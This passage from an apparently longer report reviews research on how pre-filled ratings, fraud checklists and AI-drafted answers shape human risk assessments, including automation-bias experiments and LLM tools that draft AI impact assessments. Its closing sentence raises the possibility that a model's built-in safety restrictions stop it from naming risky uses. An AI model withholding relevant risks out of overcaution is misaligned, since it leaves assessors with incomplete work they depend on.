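The key test is whether the instruction helped the pre-filled group more than the blank group. Bonner and Majors report a one-tailed p-value of 0.063 for this test. If the instruction had helped both groups equally, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in the predicted direction, about 6% of the time. Counting differences in either direction doubles that to about 13%, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The evidence that the instruction helped people with pre-filled forms at all is much stronger (one-tailed p = 0.006).

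The researchers also counted exactly what auditors had been instructed to do. An auditor who stopped worrying about the exact number might have got more directions right and more numbers wrong, and the score would show only the improvement. On an AI form, getting the direction right but the rating wrong matters only at some boundaries. On the Australian form, moving "low" to "medium" is enough to trigger the remaining sections, so getting the direction right achieves most of what the form needs. But if the correct rating was "high", a system rated "medium" would escape the requirement for a board or senior executive to govern it.

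About a quarter of the auditors couldn't correctly say afterwards whether last year's ratings had been copied into their form, and about a quarter got a similar question about the instruction wrong. Excluding them didn't change the main results. But if a quarter of participants lose track of an instruction during one online task, an office that prints the same instruction on every form for years can expect many people to stop reading it.

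The researchers also asked the auditors about their attitudes. Without the instruction, pre-filling reduced the number of correct ratings by about 3.4 among auditors who cared less about accuracy, compared with 0.6 among those who cared most. Pre-filling also did more harm among auditors who thought it acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure. The auditors answered the questions about accuracy after finishing the task, so some may have described their attitudes in a way that fitted what they had just done.

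Regret may still play a part, although the questions about it showed nothing. They were meant to distinguish auditors who feared wrongly changing a rating from those who feared wrongly keeping one, but the answers divided into worries about missing an error and worries about running over budget.

Junior auditors are a reasonable stand-in for project officers who rarely assess risk. Senior auditors might spot more changes, or they might rely on last year's work even more after years of repeating it. Bonner and Majors raise the second possibility but didn't test it. Two of the three researchers from the earlier experiment also worked on the 2025 one, which used the same task, so it is a useful but not independent check on the first result.

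### Fraud checklists

A form with no pre-filled answers can also influence an assessor through the choice of risks it lists. Researchers have studied this with fraud checklists, which include warning signs such as heavy debt or a board controlled by one family.

Karen Pincus ran the best-known early experiment in 1989. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* reports that auditors, some with a checklist and some without, assessed either a company that had committed fraud or one that hadn't. The checklist made no significant difference for the honest company, but auditors with the checklist rated the risk at the fraudulent company lower than those without it.

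In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) tested 69 auditors on a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those with a standard checklist again rated the risk lower. Because the company was fraudulent, a lower rating was a worse one, so this is more direct evidence of downward bias than the experiments with last year's ratings.

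Some of the auditors also received a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of checks. They designed less effective checks for this fraud than auditors who didn't have one, according to a benchmark validated by a panel of experts, and were no more willing to ask fraud specialists for help. A higher risk rating made auditors more willing to consult a specialist but didn't lead them to plan better checks themselves. If the same is true of AI assessments, the main harm from a rating that is too low may be that nobody consults someone who knows more.

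Later results are less consistent. Wood gave 140 more experienced auditors a case about a textbook publisher, in a version with a lower risk of fraud and a version with a higher one. Some received only relevant facts. Others also read irrelevant ones, for instance that the company had cut one of its 11 holidays. They rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9, and the averages were:

| Case | Facts given | With checklist | Without checklist |
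|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Relevant only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Lower risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| Higher risk | Relevant only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| Higher risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 6.50 | 6.60 |

Irrelevant details lowered checklist users' ratings by 0.63 on average and hardly affected the other auditors' ratings. Wood concludes that checklists make auditors more easily swayed by such details. The table doesn't support a general claim that checklists lower ratings, because the two groups' averages over the four rows are almost equal, at 5.98 and 5.91. In the higher-risk case with only relevant facts, which most resembles a clear warning, the checklist users gave a higher rating than the others.

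Even the evidence for the finding about irrelevant details is weak. The one-tailed p-value is 0.040, and the effect is clearest in the higher-risk case, partly because auditors without a checklist raised their ratings after reading irrelevant details such as holidays. Nobody had predicted that increase, and it may be noise.

Other researchers have found that lists help. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) cites a study in which auditors with a questionnaire found more weaknesses in a company's internal controls than auditors without one. It also cites work by Eining and colleagues in which a checklist did not help auditors assess fraud, but a more advanced expert system helped them tell fraud from honest accounts.

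*On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* (Boritz and Timoshenko, 2014) argues that people have read too much into the poor results for checklists. Some of the criticism applies to generic checklists that one auditor fills in alone and then turns into an overall rating by personal judgment. A checklist may help auditors find risks even if it is a poor tool for deciding the overall rating.

AI forms often handle that second step differently. The Australian form uses the highest of its eight ratings as the overall rating, so seven lower ratings can't offset one "high". Canada's questionnaire adds up points by a fixed rule. The fraud experiments are therefore a better guide to how an officer might misjudge a single risk than to how the overall result is calculated.

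### How a list narrows attention

Haste doesn't seem to explain the problems with checklists, though it partly explains those with pre-filled ratings. In Wood's study, checklist users took 26 minutes on average, compared with 23 for the others.

Pincus suspected that people with a list consider fewer of the relevant facts, and that they weigh good and neutral signs as well as bad ones, while people without a list concentrate on the bad. Wood explains that a checklist describes a typical fraud, so auditors ask how closely the client resembles it. Anything that doesn't match can seem like evidence of honesty, even if it has nothing to do with fraud. A long column of "no" answers might reassure an AI assessor in the same way, even if most of the questions concern dangers the system could never have posed.

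A list can also determine when people stop looking. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding asked experienced auditors to think aloud as they identified a client's main risks. The auditors combined several ways of deciding when they knew enough. They generally favoured building up a picture of the business and searching until nothing in it looked odd, and this approach led to better results. Another way is to stop after covering every item on a mental list, but a list doesn't respond to unusual circumstances. An officer who has rated all eight risks on the Australian form has finished section 3, even if the most worrying risk is that staff will forget how to do the work without the system.

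White and Harding also gave some auditors a written checklist, but most ignored it and a few used it to review their work at the end. Experienced people may therefore not be influenced by a list they are free to ignore, but officers who must complete every field can't ignore theirs.

Completing a checklist about one subject may even make people more lenient about another. Van Rinsum and colleagues asked 55 experienced auditors in the Netherlands to judge accounting methods that made a company's results look better without breaking any rule. Half of them first completed a checklist of required disclosures, all of which the accounts contained. These auditors judged the methods more acceptable than the others did, even though complete disclosure has no bearing on whether the methods were appropriate.

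The effect was stronger among auditors who were told that the company's management had hired them than among those hired by an independent committee. Each of the four groups had about 14 people, so this difference is uncertain. It still matters for AI assessments because a project officer is closer to the project than any outside auditor. An officer who has just confirmed that the privacy notice, contract and security certificate are in order could also worry less about unfair discrimination, without having checked for it.

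American audit rules changed partly in response to such concerns. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditors' Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2003) explained a new standard that warned auditors not to treat its examples of fraud risks as complete. The article cited research in which auditors who used open-ended questions to develop their own risk factors outperformed those with a checklist of the examples. The standard also supplied one answer in advance by saying that auditors should ordinarily presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue. Auditors who decide there is no such risk must write down their reasons.

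## Do people catch errors in AI-written drafts?

An auditor can find many errors in last year's answers by asking what has changed since then. That doesn't work on a model-drafted answer, because the language model wrote it for the current system. The assessor has to compare the draft with the facts, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

Researchers split automation bias into *omission errors*, where people miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, and *commission errors*, where they follow the machine although other information contradicts it. Suppose a model drafts a risk assessment for a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits. An officer reviewing the draft makes an omission error by not adding people who speak little English, whom the draft leaves out but the officer would have thought of when filling in a blank form. The officer makes a commission error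 by accepting the draft's claim that the privacy risk is "low" because the chatbot stores no personal data, although the project file lists the personal data it stores.

### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated plane with a computerised aid to people who flew without one. Eighty students each made eight short flights, in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had the aid, which announced when to respond and what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

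Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, compares students who worked with and without an automated aid. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

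The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, below its actual rate of 94%, and still didn't check it against the gauges, so blind faith doesn't explain their behavior. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may therefore do little for an assessor who already believes that it does. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

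Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7, although Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have lowered their total only if it had been wrong on more than about 20% of events. An AI draft could likewise make an assessment more accurate overall while causing the assessor to miss errors they would have caught alone.

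The students had to react within seconds while steering, whereas an assessor can spend an afternoon on a risk form. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two errors exist than of how often assessors would make them.

### What makes people check less

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, reviews later research. It concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it.

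People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for risk forms because an officer can check in minutes whether a system stores personal data, but may need weeks of testing to check whether unfair discrimination is "unlikely".

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how the type of error affects whether people catch it. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these figures themselves, basing the errors on the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31%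 of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were on every screen.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so these rates don't show how much harm the suggestions did. The rates do suggest which errors people would miss on a risk form. An officer will probably notice the wrong agency name, but may not notice that a harm rated "minor" in the draft would be "moderate" under the guidance.

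Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the other participants did, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct errors. But the same participants also rejected fewer *correct* suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66%.

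Evidence on the effect of a system's past reliability is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Three suggestions may be too few to change anyone's mind, especially compared with months of using a chatbot at work.

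People's general attitude to AI mattered more. Those who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. If this holds for risk forms, a team keen to introduce an AI system may be a poor choice to check an AI-written assessment of it, even if nobody on the team is trying to get a low rating.

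Accountability may help, but telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance did not significantly reduce errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Requiring a signature on a form therefore won't necessarily make a careless officer check it more carefully.

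### Ratings of cancer risk

Most research on AI drafts is about facts, labels or diagnoses, but two experiments with radiologists are about ratings of risk. Radiologists sort breast scans into numbered BI-RADS categories by how likely cancer is, and the category guides what happens next. A rating that is too low can end the investigation, as it can on an AI risk form.

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written cases generated by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and an interpretation, which either fitted the case or were deliberately wrong. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The trainees chose a category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or another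 scan in a few months.

Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on real mammograms, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested the categories. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Here are the shares of correct answers in both experiments:

| Experiment | Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
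|---|---|---|---|
| Atman and colleagues, recommendations | Early trainees | 77% | 45% |
| Atman and colleagues, recommendations | Advanced trainees | 91% | 89% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, categories | Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, categories | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, categories | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected the advanced trainees much better than the very experienced radiologists. One likely reason is that the trainees read descriptions of the scans, so they could see when a very low estimate didn't match a worrying description, while the radiologists had to find the contradiction in an image. Specialists who review an AI risk form may do well if the project file plainly contradicts the draft, and less well if they have to work out the risk from a technical design.

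The wrong estimates misled early trainees in both directions. When a cancer case came with an estimate that was too low, the share of correct recommendations fell from 92% to 48%. When a harmless case came with one that was too high, it fell from 76% to 48%. The drop was larger for cancer cases, but each percentage comes from only 25 answers, and Atman and colleagues found no significant difference between types of case in how often trainees followed a wrong estimate. So the experiment shows that wrong estimates make risk ratings less accurate, but not that people follow low estimates more readily than high ones.

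Both experiments compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so some of the gap comes from right suggestions helping people. A study of 223 health professionals also measured accuracy without AI advice. According to the medical education review, right advice made correct decisions much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

Similar drafts could soon appear on other risk forms. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 police tasks that language models could plausibly take over within five years. One is using a witness's statement to answer the questions on a risk assessment template. An officer would then face the same choice as the trainees, usually without knowing whether the estimate was right.

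### Drafts that doctors approve

People trained in how language models fail still miss some of their errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

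Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. The loss on the three altered recommendations was probably about twice as large, because the other three were the same for both groups. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

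Approving a finished text is closer to what an officer does with a drafted risk assessment than diagnosing a patient is. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it. For each error, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates, so only about a quarter to a third caught it. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

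The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, and tired doctors make mistakes without AI drafts too. But most of the doctors in the study let serious errors through, even though they were experts on the subject of the messages.

A pilot at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, compared AI-written and doctor-written summaries of hospital stays. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written text, but senior doctors then found more errors in it. An organisation that judges AI drafts by how little staff change them could therefore prefer the drafts with more errors.

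### When everyone agrees with the model

Some questions on a risk form, such as whether a portrayal is demeaning, have no single correct answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a similarly subjective task. They had 410 online workers label quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote.

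Without suggestions, a majority of the five participants chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given the New York quotes. When they saw GPT-4's labels, this rose to between 81% and 87%. When the labels were highlighted on the form itself, all five agreed with GPT-4 on 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions. Participants felt more confident with the suggestions but took no less time.

These results show that GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labeling, but not that they introduced errors, since GPT-4's labels may sometimes have been better. The influence was large enough to change the overall findings. The label "basing decisions on data" was applied to four of the 200 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with them. If many agencies used the same model to draft their risk assessments, a risk could seem common or rare across government because the model tends to include or omit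 it.

Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence when they have all read the same draft. If an assessing officer and an approving officer both accept a model's "low" rating, they haven't made two independent judgments.

Highlighting the labels on the form did not influence the majority much more than listing them under the quote. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from seeing the suggestion, so leaving the field beside it empty may not help much.

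### When people ignore good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors, some of whom could use a language model alongside their usual resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, and others may have asked questions that didn't produce good answers.

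Beck and colleagues found a clearer case of people rejecting correct advice. One of the figures they suggested to participants was right, but participants had to know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity to see why. Only 21% accepted it. A lack of relevant knowledge can lead people to reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones.

In daily work, doctors don't keep everything that a model drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that use was low in hospital pilots and that doctors nearly always had to edit the drafts. Doctors kept more of what AI drafted for longer documents, using AI-written text in 57% of final notes for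 384 hospital discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

Effort might explain the difference. A doctor can write a two-line reply faster than they can fix a bad one, but a summary of a week in hospital takes much longer to write from scratch. An AI risk assessment with 12 sections is more like the summary.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments and found none. A classifier could barely tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The researchers call this compelling evidence against copying. But if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look much the same even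 if they had copied from it.

People working without a draft also miss a lot, so rejecting all drafts would be a mistake. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about speakers in short texts, such as whether someone was vegetarian. Their labels were usually right, but for most types of clue they missed many examples, often around half. A language model found some of these. The figures come from texts where people and the model disagreed, so they overstate how much people miss in general. Still, omissions are a serious problem on a risk form, and a draft that lists an overlooked risk helps even if it rates that risk wrongly.

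### Why better models leave errors that are harder to notice

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. This can happen even if they check just as carefully, because the obvious errors disappear first.

A newer model can leave fewer errors in the final answers even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in its drafts. Suppose an older model drafts 100 answers with ten swapped digits and ten misapplied rules. At the rates Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would catch 8.2 of the swapped digits and 3.1 of the misapplied rules. That is 57% of all the errors, and about nine would remain. If a newer model swaps no digits and misapplies only five rules, reviewers would catch 31% of its errors, and between three and four would remain.

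People may also check the newer model's answers less carefully because errors are rarer. Reviewers who catch every error find an average of one per five answers with the older model and one per 20 with the newer one. If they get bored and catch only 10% of the newer model's errors, 4.5 remain, about half of the nine that remain with the older model. Even if they stopped checking altogether, only five would remain. The newer model would leave more errors only if it were not much better than the older one. For example, if it misapplied 12 rules and reviewers caught 10% of those errors, about 11 would remain.

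The number of errors can also be misleading, because some errors matter more than others. A single wrong answer of "low" on the Australian form can end the assessment early, while ten swapped digits in a system's description may not change its rating.

The experiments probably overstate the total harm a good current model would do, because the researchers planted so many errors. In the Pakistani trial, three of the six recommendations were wrong, and in the mammogram study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. But reviewers who see errors that often have more reason to stay alert than an officer who has approved 50 good drafts in a row, so the officer might catch an even smaller share of the errors.

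## Do AI-drafted impact assessments reveal more risks or fewer?

The best argument for pre-filling is that people often write very little when they start from nothing.

Developers who publish AI models on the website Hugging Face can attach a *model card*, a page describing what the model does and where it fails. For *RiskRAG* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues downloaded about 460,000 of these cards in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were copied exactly from another card, leaving only 2,672 different risk sections in the whole collection.

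Some developers probably leave out risks because they lack motivation rather than ideas, since Hugging Face has no strict rules about what a model card must contain. Copying another card's risk section can also be reasonable, because a model adapted from another one often has the same biases. But a copied section can't cover risks that come from a new use.

Good questions may help even without suggested answers. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), classroom teams completed one of three existing forms for an imaginary video chatbot, and the researchers concluded that such forms can help people imagine and reduce harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) mentions several newer templates, including one that 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts helped design. Researchers used this template to produce a report on an AI meeting assistant, and eight other practitioners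 and five experts found that the report contained the necessary information. This tested the finished report more than the experience of filling in the template.

### From a description to a draft

Drafting tools go further and write the answers. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition in 46 fields, because a model that isn't given a list of fields tends to name only the best-known uses. GPT-4 described each use in five parts: the field, the purpose, the technical capability, who runs the system and whom it affects. For example, a school might track attendance by matching students' faces with a database.

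A second prompt told the model to act as an experienced judge and apply the EU's AI Act. The model classified 10 of 138 uses as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk, quoting the relevant passage and giving its reasoning for each.

Other tools identify who could be harmed. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, rebuilt AHA!, an earlier tool from Microsoft and Harvard whose code is not public. The user describes the system, some of the people it affects, and the errors to consider. The language model adds more affected groups and makes a grid with a row for each group and a column for each error. In each cell, it writes a short story about that error happening to someone in that group, then states the harm. For the school, the story might be about a student whose parents get a truancy letter because the system failed to recognise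 the student's face. Further prompts cover which rights the harm affects, how to reduce it, and how severe and likely it is.

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for developers who are writing instructions for a language model. The tool generates a tree from those instructions, starting with possible uses and then moving to affected people and harms. Users can edit or add to every branch. *RiskLens* (2026) explains that the tool also retrieves reports of similar real incidents.

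Rao and colleagues' tool, RiskRAG, relies more on existing documents. It finds the model cards of the most similar models and reports of related incidents, and GPT-4o rewrites the risks in them to suit the new model. The tool then matches the risks to likely uses, adds mitigations, and ranks the risks by how many uses they affect, giving higher priority to those that have already caused a recorded incident. This ranking is a sensible start, but it can place a serious new danger low on the list because nobody has reported it yet.

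Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *AI Design*, designed a process that produces a full report. One tool, StakeLinker, collects the views of various people with a stake in the system, and another, FillGen, turns those views into a draft, which the company's regulatory experts review. Thirteen practitioners confirmed that StakeLinker gathered comprehensive input, and eight others evaluated a FillGen report on a crime analysis system. Because FillGen's draft is based on what people said, it should contain more local knowledge than one that a model writes from a short description.

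### Plausible harms, useless ratings

Zhang and colleagues ran their tool on five systems, including ones for hiring, loans and medical diagnosis, and checked the 2,189 cells by hand. They counted a harm as meaningful if it followed plausibly from the error, did real damage and affected the right person. By this standard, 93.7% of cells contained a meaningful harm, close to AHA!'s reported 93%.

That percentage leaves out the 9% of cells in which the story made no sense. If we include them, about 85% of all cells contained a meaningful harm. In one failure, the model mixed up the sender and the recipient of toxic emails, so in the story the recipient was upset that the system had missed the recipient's own toxic language.

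The tool did much worse on rights. It named a right that the harm would affect in only 58.2% of 168 cells, again leaving out those with a senseless story. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest. But it shows that a tool can be good at one part of an assessment and poor at another, which readers may not expect after several pages of sensible harms.

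The model's ratings of severity and likelihood were useless because nearly all of them were high. The prompts may explain this. The model first wrote a story in which the harm happened, then estimated the likelihood from a description of that harm, without any data on how often the system failed.

These drafts were biased toward higher risk ratings. On the Australian form, their ratings would require a full assessment for almost every system. However, an officer who sees "high" beside every risk cannot tell which are worse, and may start lowering the ratings without reading the reasons.

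The grid also limits what the tool can find. Zhang and colleagues tested only columns for kinds of error, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant. An error-free facial recognition system could still let a school track students all day, and the grid has no column for that harm unless the user adds one.

The developers of AHA! interviewed nine practitioners and academics. Some thought a long list of harms could help convince decision-makers of the dangers, while others feared people would rely on the list too much.

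### Were the experts checking or agreeing?

Herdel and colleagues tested their tool with 12 developers and 13 compliance experts. The experts saw the legal class the model had assigned to each use, along with its reasoning, and could agree or choose another class. For 94.5% of the uses, most of the experts who rated the use agreed with the model.

This number is closer to a measure of how often the experts kept the model's answer than of how accurate that answer was. The experts always saw the model's answer when they classified a use, so nobody knows how often they would have reached the same one on their own. They also agreed with each other only moderately, which Herdel and colleagues take as a sign that the task was hard and that some participants may have defaulted to the model's answer.

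The researchers deliberately mislabeled one prohibited use as "low risk" and invented a justification that imitated the text of the Act. This would have been a good test of whether experts catch a false low rating, but the researchers used it only as one of three attention checks. Participants needed to pass just two, so an expert could accept the false label and stay in the study.

When experts did disagree with the model, they sometimes wanted a higher class and sometimes a lower one. Two experts thought that robots which detect people to avoid collisions should be high-risk, because a malfunction could cost lives. When the model classified identifying suspects in video footage as high-risk, two experts wanted it prohibited and a third wanted it in the lowest class. Some of their reasons were about danger in general rather than the Act's categories, so even the majority view among experts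 isn't a reliable guide to the correct classification.

The developers, who didn't see the legal classes, judged most of the uses only slightly or moderately risky for society, although the model had put more than half in the two highest classes. A use can be high-risk in law without seeming very dangerous, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, like the inexperienced officers in the Australian pilot, the developers may have been too lenient even without a pre-filled "low". One developer said that for most colleagues, thinking about risk was "more of an afterthought".

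### Longer reports and better emails

Rao and colleagues compared RiskRAG's output with risks that developers had listed on 215 popular model cards. With the settings they chose for their user studies, the tool reproduced 75% of the developers' risks, but only 20% of the risks it produced matched one the developers had listed.

The unmatched 80% included repeats and risks that belonged to other models, but also real risks that the developers had left out. One card for a Google text model mentioned biased and harmful output. RiskRAG's additions included false statements, misinformation and poor performance in unsupported languages. The researchers read the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the risks relevant and missing from the original card. However, the draft left out a quarter of the risks that developers had thought of. Both percentages are approximate because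 Rao and colleagues matched risks by automatic text comparison.

In the first RiskRAG user study, 50 developers wrote to an imaginary manager asking for approval to use a model for screening job applicants. Each developer saw an original model card and a RiskRAG report, and 74% preferred the report. They rated it 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the card.

In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models and explained their choice. RiskRAG reports led to better explanations and more cautious decisions. Three of RiskRAG's creators scored the explanations, partly by counting the risks and mitigations mentioned. This score may overstate the benefit, because people who have just read a longer list of risks can mention more of them without having thought harder.

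*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study, in which 235 people wrote an email for or against an AI system. Those who had a short card summarising the system's risks and benefits worked faster and wrote better emails than those who had the full report. In all these experiments, people used a document that somebody else had finished, and they didn't have to find out what was wrong with it or sign it.

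### Teams with and without AI help

The closest thing to a blank-form comparison comes from Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, who acted as developers and listed the benefits, risks and mitigations of an AI system. Six teams considered a chatbot companion and four considered a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, further ideas or examples of real incidents, and the other half worked without it. They listed:

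| System | Team | Benefits | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | With AI | 68 | 96 | 78 |
| Chatbot | Without AI | 29 | 80 | 54 |
| Kidney allocation | With AI | 33 | 46 | 59 |
| Kidney allocation | Without AI | 27 | 42 | 29 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed 48% more items. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report a 22% increase, but that is the increase in benefits alone. The increase in all items, calculated from their counts, is 41%.

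AI help revealed more risks, but the totals hide a larger proportional increase in benefits and mitigations, which make a system look better. The chatbot teams with AI listed more than twice as many benefits but only 20% more risks. For the kidney system, mitigations doubled while risks rose by 10%, from 42 to 46.

The extra risks seem to be substantive. Outside raters with experience in law or AI engineering judged the risks that teams with AI listed for the chatbot to be more plausible, likely and severe, on average, than those from teams without it. For the kidney system, they saw no significant difference on those three points, though the risks from teams with AI were more specific to the system. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps more when a team knows enough about the subject to build on its ideas.

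People also did much of the extra work themselves. Less than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI tool. If that was true of the chatbot teams, their members wrote at least 181 of the 242 items, more than the 163 the other teams produced.

After the workshop, members of the chatbot teams with AI felt less anxious about the system than the others, at 1.77 compared with 2.47 on a five-point scale. They were also more comfortable using it or recommending it to a friend or relative, at 2.74 compared with 1.97. The teams that considered the kidney system showed no such change. The chatbot teams with AI had listed more risks, but their lower anxiety may be reasonable, since they had also thought of more ways to reduce those risks. If they then had to choose between "possible" and "unlikely" on a form, though, the reassurance could lower their ratings despite their longer list.

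Only three teams on each side assessed the chatbot and only two the kidney system, so one unusually productive team could account for much of a difference. The tool also differed from a pre-filled form in that its final version offered ideas only on request, because people had found an early version that posted them every few minutes intrusive. Several teams preferred to write down their own ideas before using the tool. Someone who opens a form with 12 completed sections can't start that way, and may be less critical of the answers as a result. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

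### The comparison that is missing

These user studies measured whether people liked the output, agreed with it, wrote better emails or listed more items. None of them gave some assessors a drafted assessment and others a blank one, and checked whether the final ratings were right. Govers and colleagues note that teams already use language models to pre-fill impact assessments, and that guidance for practitioners rarely includes systematic evidence on how well this works.

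Counting the risks on the finished form isn't enough to tell whether AI drafts reveal more risks or fewer. Suppose a draft lists 15 real risks and five that don't apply, and the assessor signs it unchanged. The form has 20 entries, compared with the eight the same person might have found alone, but five are wrong and one of those eight may be missing. Researchers would also need to count the wrong entries that people delete and the missing risks that they add. Experiments on reviewing AI drafts in medicine and other fields suggest that people would miss many of the errors, but those experiments mostly concern wrong answers rather than incomplete lists.

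### Would everyone miss the same risks?

If many organisations use the same model, they may all leave out the same danger. In an invented example, a hundred hospitals buy similar AI systems, each with 20 real risks. On a blank form, every hospital has a 40% chance of noticing each risk, so the average form lists eight, and about 40 hospitals list any given risk. Then all the hospitals start using one model, whose drafts always list the same 15 risks. Staff keep those and have a 10% chance of noticing each of the other five, so the average form now lists 15.5 risks, but only about 10 hospitals list any given one of those five.

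The average form now lists 15.5 risks, almost twice as many as before. But only about ten hospitals list each of the five risks that the model leaves out, down from 40. If staff stopped adding risks altogether, no hospital would list those five, and a regulator might take the agreement among 100 forms as a sign that the list was complete.

Some evidence suggests that models' omissions follow a pattern. Govers and colleagues observed that the AI's suggestions were mostly about what the model could do or get wrong, while people thought more about effects on society and effects over time. Herdel and colleagues' tool covered 96% of the uses of facial recognition they had found in the research literature. One of the three it missed, smart glasses that show the names and social media activity of the people the wearer looks at, is the sort of use an assessment should consider. The researchers also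 warn that a model's built-in safety restrictions could stop it from mentioning some risky uses.

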